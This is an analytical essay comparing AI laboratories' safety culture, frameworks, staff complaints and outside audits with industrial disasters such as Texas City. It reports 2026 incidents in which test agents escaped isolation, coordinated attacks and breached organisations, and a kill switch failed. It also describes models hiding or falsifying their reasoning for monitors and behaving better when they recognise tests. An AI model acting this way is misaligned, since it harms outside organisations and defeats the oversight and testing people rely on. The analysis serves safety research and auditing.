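Most leading AI companies have published a framework that describes how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a typical company could close much of its shortfall by adopting what other AI companies already do.

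The governance scores, which include risk culture, come closest to measuring management commitment. The median was 20%, while a company that copied every peer's best practice would score 75%. Most companies scored zero for having an executive whose job is to manage risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Many policies say that the company "may consider" a pause but leave unclear who would decide on one or who could veto the decision. Several policies measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards.

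A low score for a written safety framework doesn't show that a company behaves badly. According to the study, a framework may not reflect actual practice, and the grades measure whether commitments were present, not how good they were. BP had a written goal of no accidents and no harm to people, so a good written commitment doesn't show that a company is safe either. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, so its 34% describes an older document. California now fines large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague.

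The frameworks can't show how much a company spends on safety. At Texas City, the budget cuts were the most telling evidence. The comparable figures at an AI laboratory would be the number of people working on safety and their share of computing power. Both are hard to measure from outside, because a researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably is arguably improving both the product and its safety.

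### What staff say

OpenAI's staff complained about its priorities well before the incidents of 2026. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led the company's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune (2024)). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about its core priorities. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had greatly reduced the number of researchers working on catastrophic risk. The article named eight others who had left, besides Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The turnover continued, and Gizmodo remarked on how often OpenAI lost its safety leaders.

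In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). More than 1,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a petition to slow down.

The most detailed complaint came from David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October and called its culture broken in an essay for The Atlantic. Over three and a half years he had led the drafting of its current policy on dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Robinson said in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this had worked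 well for chatbots but did not suit agents that act in the world. He wanted laboratories to run more like airports or nuclear plants, where one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe (thezvi, a newsletter on AI, quotes this part of the essay).

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to (The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). Joshua Achiam, who still works there, called the core of Robinson's criticism substantial and correct. Another employee, who posts as "roon", defended iterative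 deployment, arguing that if the technology is now too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that by using it.

Roon has a point that the Hugging Face attack taught the industry something. But learning from a failure requires surviving it. In the same exchange, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI until 2024, distinguished problems that only real use reveals from flaws that a company already knows about when it releases a product. People learn only from the first kind. Texas City's operators learned nothing new each time the tower overfilled, and no manager read the records.

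In November, Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could release their most powerful models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

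### How much weight the complaints can bear

These data are weak by the standards of safety research. Every person quoted volunteered, and two dozen sources could represent most of a company's safety researchers or a small unhappy group. The Baker Panel's survey at BP, by contrast, covered 72% of the workforce. People who resign in protest are likely to be the most worried, and Robinson says he hired a public relations firm but that the decision to speak was his own.

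Staff who stay have reasons to keep quiet. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars that depend partly on their staying. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, but they may also have made others more careful about what they write down. At Transocean, fear of dismissal made crews hesitate when filling in their safety cards.

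The timing of the complaints also matters, because workers tend to think less of management after an accident. Robinson's essay cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence, so his complaint is like a survey taken after the injuries. Leike made his two years before the attack, so it is closer to a prediction. But it was very general, and if a company loses senior people every few months, almost any accident there will come after a warning of that kind.

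Some staff in the AI industry have an unusual amount of power. Operators at Texas City feared a catastrophe but could do little about it, whereas a leading AI researcher can move to a competitor. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first to keep such people. Researchers say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

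If they are right, executives' beliefs shape what staff perceive, but staff also change what executives do. A laboratory could then become careless without any change at the top, if the researchers who objected left. OpenAI, however, says that the speed of the technology's progress drives its positions, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. All three explanations predict the same decisions, so an outsider still can't infer an executive's beliefs from those decisions.

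### Agents that got out

The 2026 incidents are the AI industry's nearest equivalent to gas leaks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Tom's Hardware reported that a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent in a later incident at OpenAI.

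CoinGape reports that Anthropic has since stopped giving its internal tests live access to the internet. Like fitting a flare at a refinery, this removes a route for the hazard instead of relying on good behaviour. It also raises the questions of who approved the old arrangement and what the alternative would have cost, which the Chemical Safety Board asked about Texas City's blowdown drum.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have established whether executives' decisions contributed to the incidents. METR studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, which matters a great deal for future models. But an inquiry like the one at Texas City would have collected the budget for the test, the emails about its deadline and any earlier warnings about its isolation. Without these, the incidents show that containment failed at two companies whose chief executives both say they take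 the danger seriously, but not whether companies with less worried leaders would have done worse.

### Surveys that would suit a laboratory

A regular staff survey would be the easiest tool to copy. An outside body would need to run it, ask the same questions at every company and publish the response rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a compatible proposal. Independent auditors would examine whole companies, with access to governance records and staff interviews, and would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as safety culture.

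The survey of chemical sites suggests asking staff about what they see in their own work, such as prompt repairs, rather than about what managers focus on. An AI laboratory could ask its staff whether managers fix known flaws before a launch, whether their team has ever postponed a test because the test environment was not fully isolated, and what happened to the last person who raised a concern.

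Researchers would learn almost nothing from comparing companies, though, because there are so few. Across the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, a correlation would have to reach about ±0.58 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between commitment and later incidents were −0.27, the average for injuries, a study of all 12 would have only about a 13% chance of detecting it.

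There are more teams than companies, and a large laboratory may well have the 105 or so needed to detect a correlation of that size fairly reliably. Teams also make experiments possible, like Zohar's with supervisors. A laboratory could randomly choose half its team leaders to receive fortnightly reports on how often they discussed containment with their staff, then count how many agent runs each team started before completing the required checks. This would be cheap, but it would test only the effect of team leaders, not that of the chief executive, because all the teams would share the same one.

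### Counting incidents without being misled

Counts of unauthorised actions by agents could serve the same purpose as offshore leak statistics if companies graded the actions by severity and divided the counts by the amount of work the agents did. Companies would also have to report how thoroughly they monitored the agents, because better monitoring raises the count. Suppose a laboratory's agents take 200 unauthorised actions in one quarter and its monitors catch 20% of them, so it reports 40. In the next quarter, better training halves the true number to 100, but better monitoring catches 80%, so it reports 80. A bonus for a low count would therefore reward switching off the monitors.

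The opposite error, a figure that improves while the danger grows, misled BP's executives about Texas City. AI companies face the same problem because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy monitors. If a model misbehaved in 1% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.1% of those it recognised as tests (both figures are invented), the tests it recognised would understate its rate of misbehaviour tenfold.

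| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests it recognises | 50% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour that testers measure | 0.55% | 0.19% |
| Misbehaviour in ordinary use | 1% | 1% |

The measured rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but the newer model is no safer. If it is also better at hacking, it is more dangerous. Running more of the same tests would measure the rate more precisely but, as with BP's injury rate, would not show how safe the model is.

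Unlike the corroded pipes in the BP case, a capable AI model could in principle work out what its testers are measuring and adjust its behaviour. The older industries offer little guidance on this problem. The closest precedent is probably a workforce that hides injuries, where the remedy was to use measurements that didn't depend on the workers' cooperation. For AI, this would mean recording what agents do on a network and keeping the records where the agents can't alter them.

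### Outside evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised resemble the resident inspectors whom the NRC stations at reactors. Amodei wants the evaluators to check whether a company follows its stated practices, and to report incidents. Brundage and colleagues argue for such checks in general, citing the poor record of companies in other industries that check their own work.

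Having evaluators on site won't be enough by itself, since Davis-Besse had a resident inspector too. Evaluators need to know which anomalies matter, and hardly anybody does at laboratories whose models surprise their own developers. They also need someone to act on their reports, because the power to report is much weaker than the power to stop a training run. Even the NRC, which could have ordered Davis-Besse to shut down, agreed to a delay.

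Another weak point is that the companies would usually pay their own auditors, much as BP paid for the Baker Panel. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that companies be unable to shop around for a lenient auditor, and that researchers explore other ways to fund audits. They also describe four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, evaluators have to trust much of what the company tells them.

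Random inspections reduced injuries at small Californian firms, which is some reason to expect outside scrutiny to help at AI laboratories. But those inspectors could check machines against specific rules, such as where a guard should be. AI has few such rules, and the agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September left them to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware.

### No accident record and no agreed hazard

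Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor because they have thousands of reactor-years of experience and a fair idea of how cores melt. AI companies have neither. If a dozen of them had each worked on advanced systems for five years without a catastrophe, that would be 60 company-years with no events. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly risk would be about 3/60, or 5% per company. Showing that the risk was below the reactor guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 company-years without a catastrophe. These figures also assume that the hazard stays constant, but each new model changes it.

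Specialists also disagree about what the hazard is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses safety science to argue that AI is much less novel than its developers think. Kroll, Smart and colleagues find the preconditions of earlier disasters throughout the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a reluctance to hear bad news. They recommend senior safety posts, honest reviews of near misses and jobs for people who habitually find fault. But they reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, the scenario that worries Amodei. They think the harm comes from how people and organisations use AI systems, as when a hospital algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it measured need by past spending.

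Stelling and colleagues think that AI differs from the older industries, which became safer by learning from a long series of accidents. Some AI accidents could be irreversible or worldwide, leaving nobody to apply the lesson. Capabilities can improve unpredictably before safeguards exist. Models might also hide what they can do or get around their restrictions.

The two views need not conflict in practice. Kroll and colleagues' list fits the 2026 incidents fairly well, because a badly configured test is an ordinary organisational failure. A laboratory that followed their advice would probably have had fewer incidents. Their claim that the dangers behind past disasters were well known beforehand has the usual weakness of studies that start from disasters. Their argument also covers only risks that resemble past ones. A model that deliberately evades its developers would be a new kind of hazard,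 and we can infer little about it from the fact that earlier fears about new technology often proved exaggerated.

The difference affects Robinson's main proposal. Redundancy works in aircraft because independent parts seldom fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail one time in 1,000. Now suppose that in 2% of cases the model is capable enough to defeat all three at once. The chance of complete failure becomes

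0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

or about one in 48, and nearly all of it comes from the cases in which the safeguards share a weakness. A fourth safeguard of the same sort would barely change the figure. Fukushima's emergency generators failed in this way, because one wave flooded most of them.

Robinson appears to accept this limit. He told WBOI that if a model becomes better at getting out of its container than people are at keeping it in, they will have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing, and in his essay he asks for new science to make that possible. A refinery executive who believes in the danger can order equipment that engineers know will work, such as a flare. An AI executive with the same belief can slow down, fund research and tighten containment, but can't yet buy a safeguard that is known to work as a flare does.
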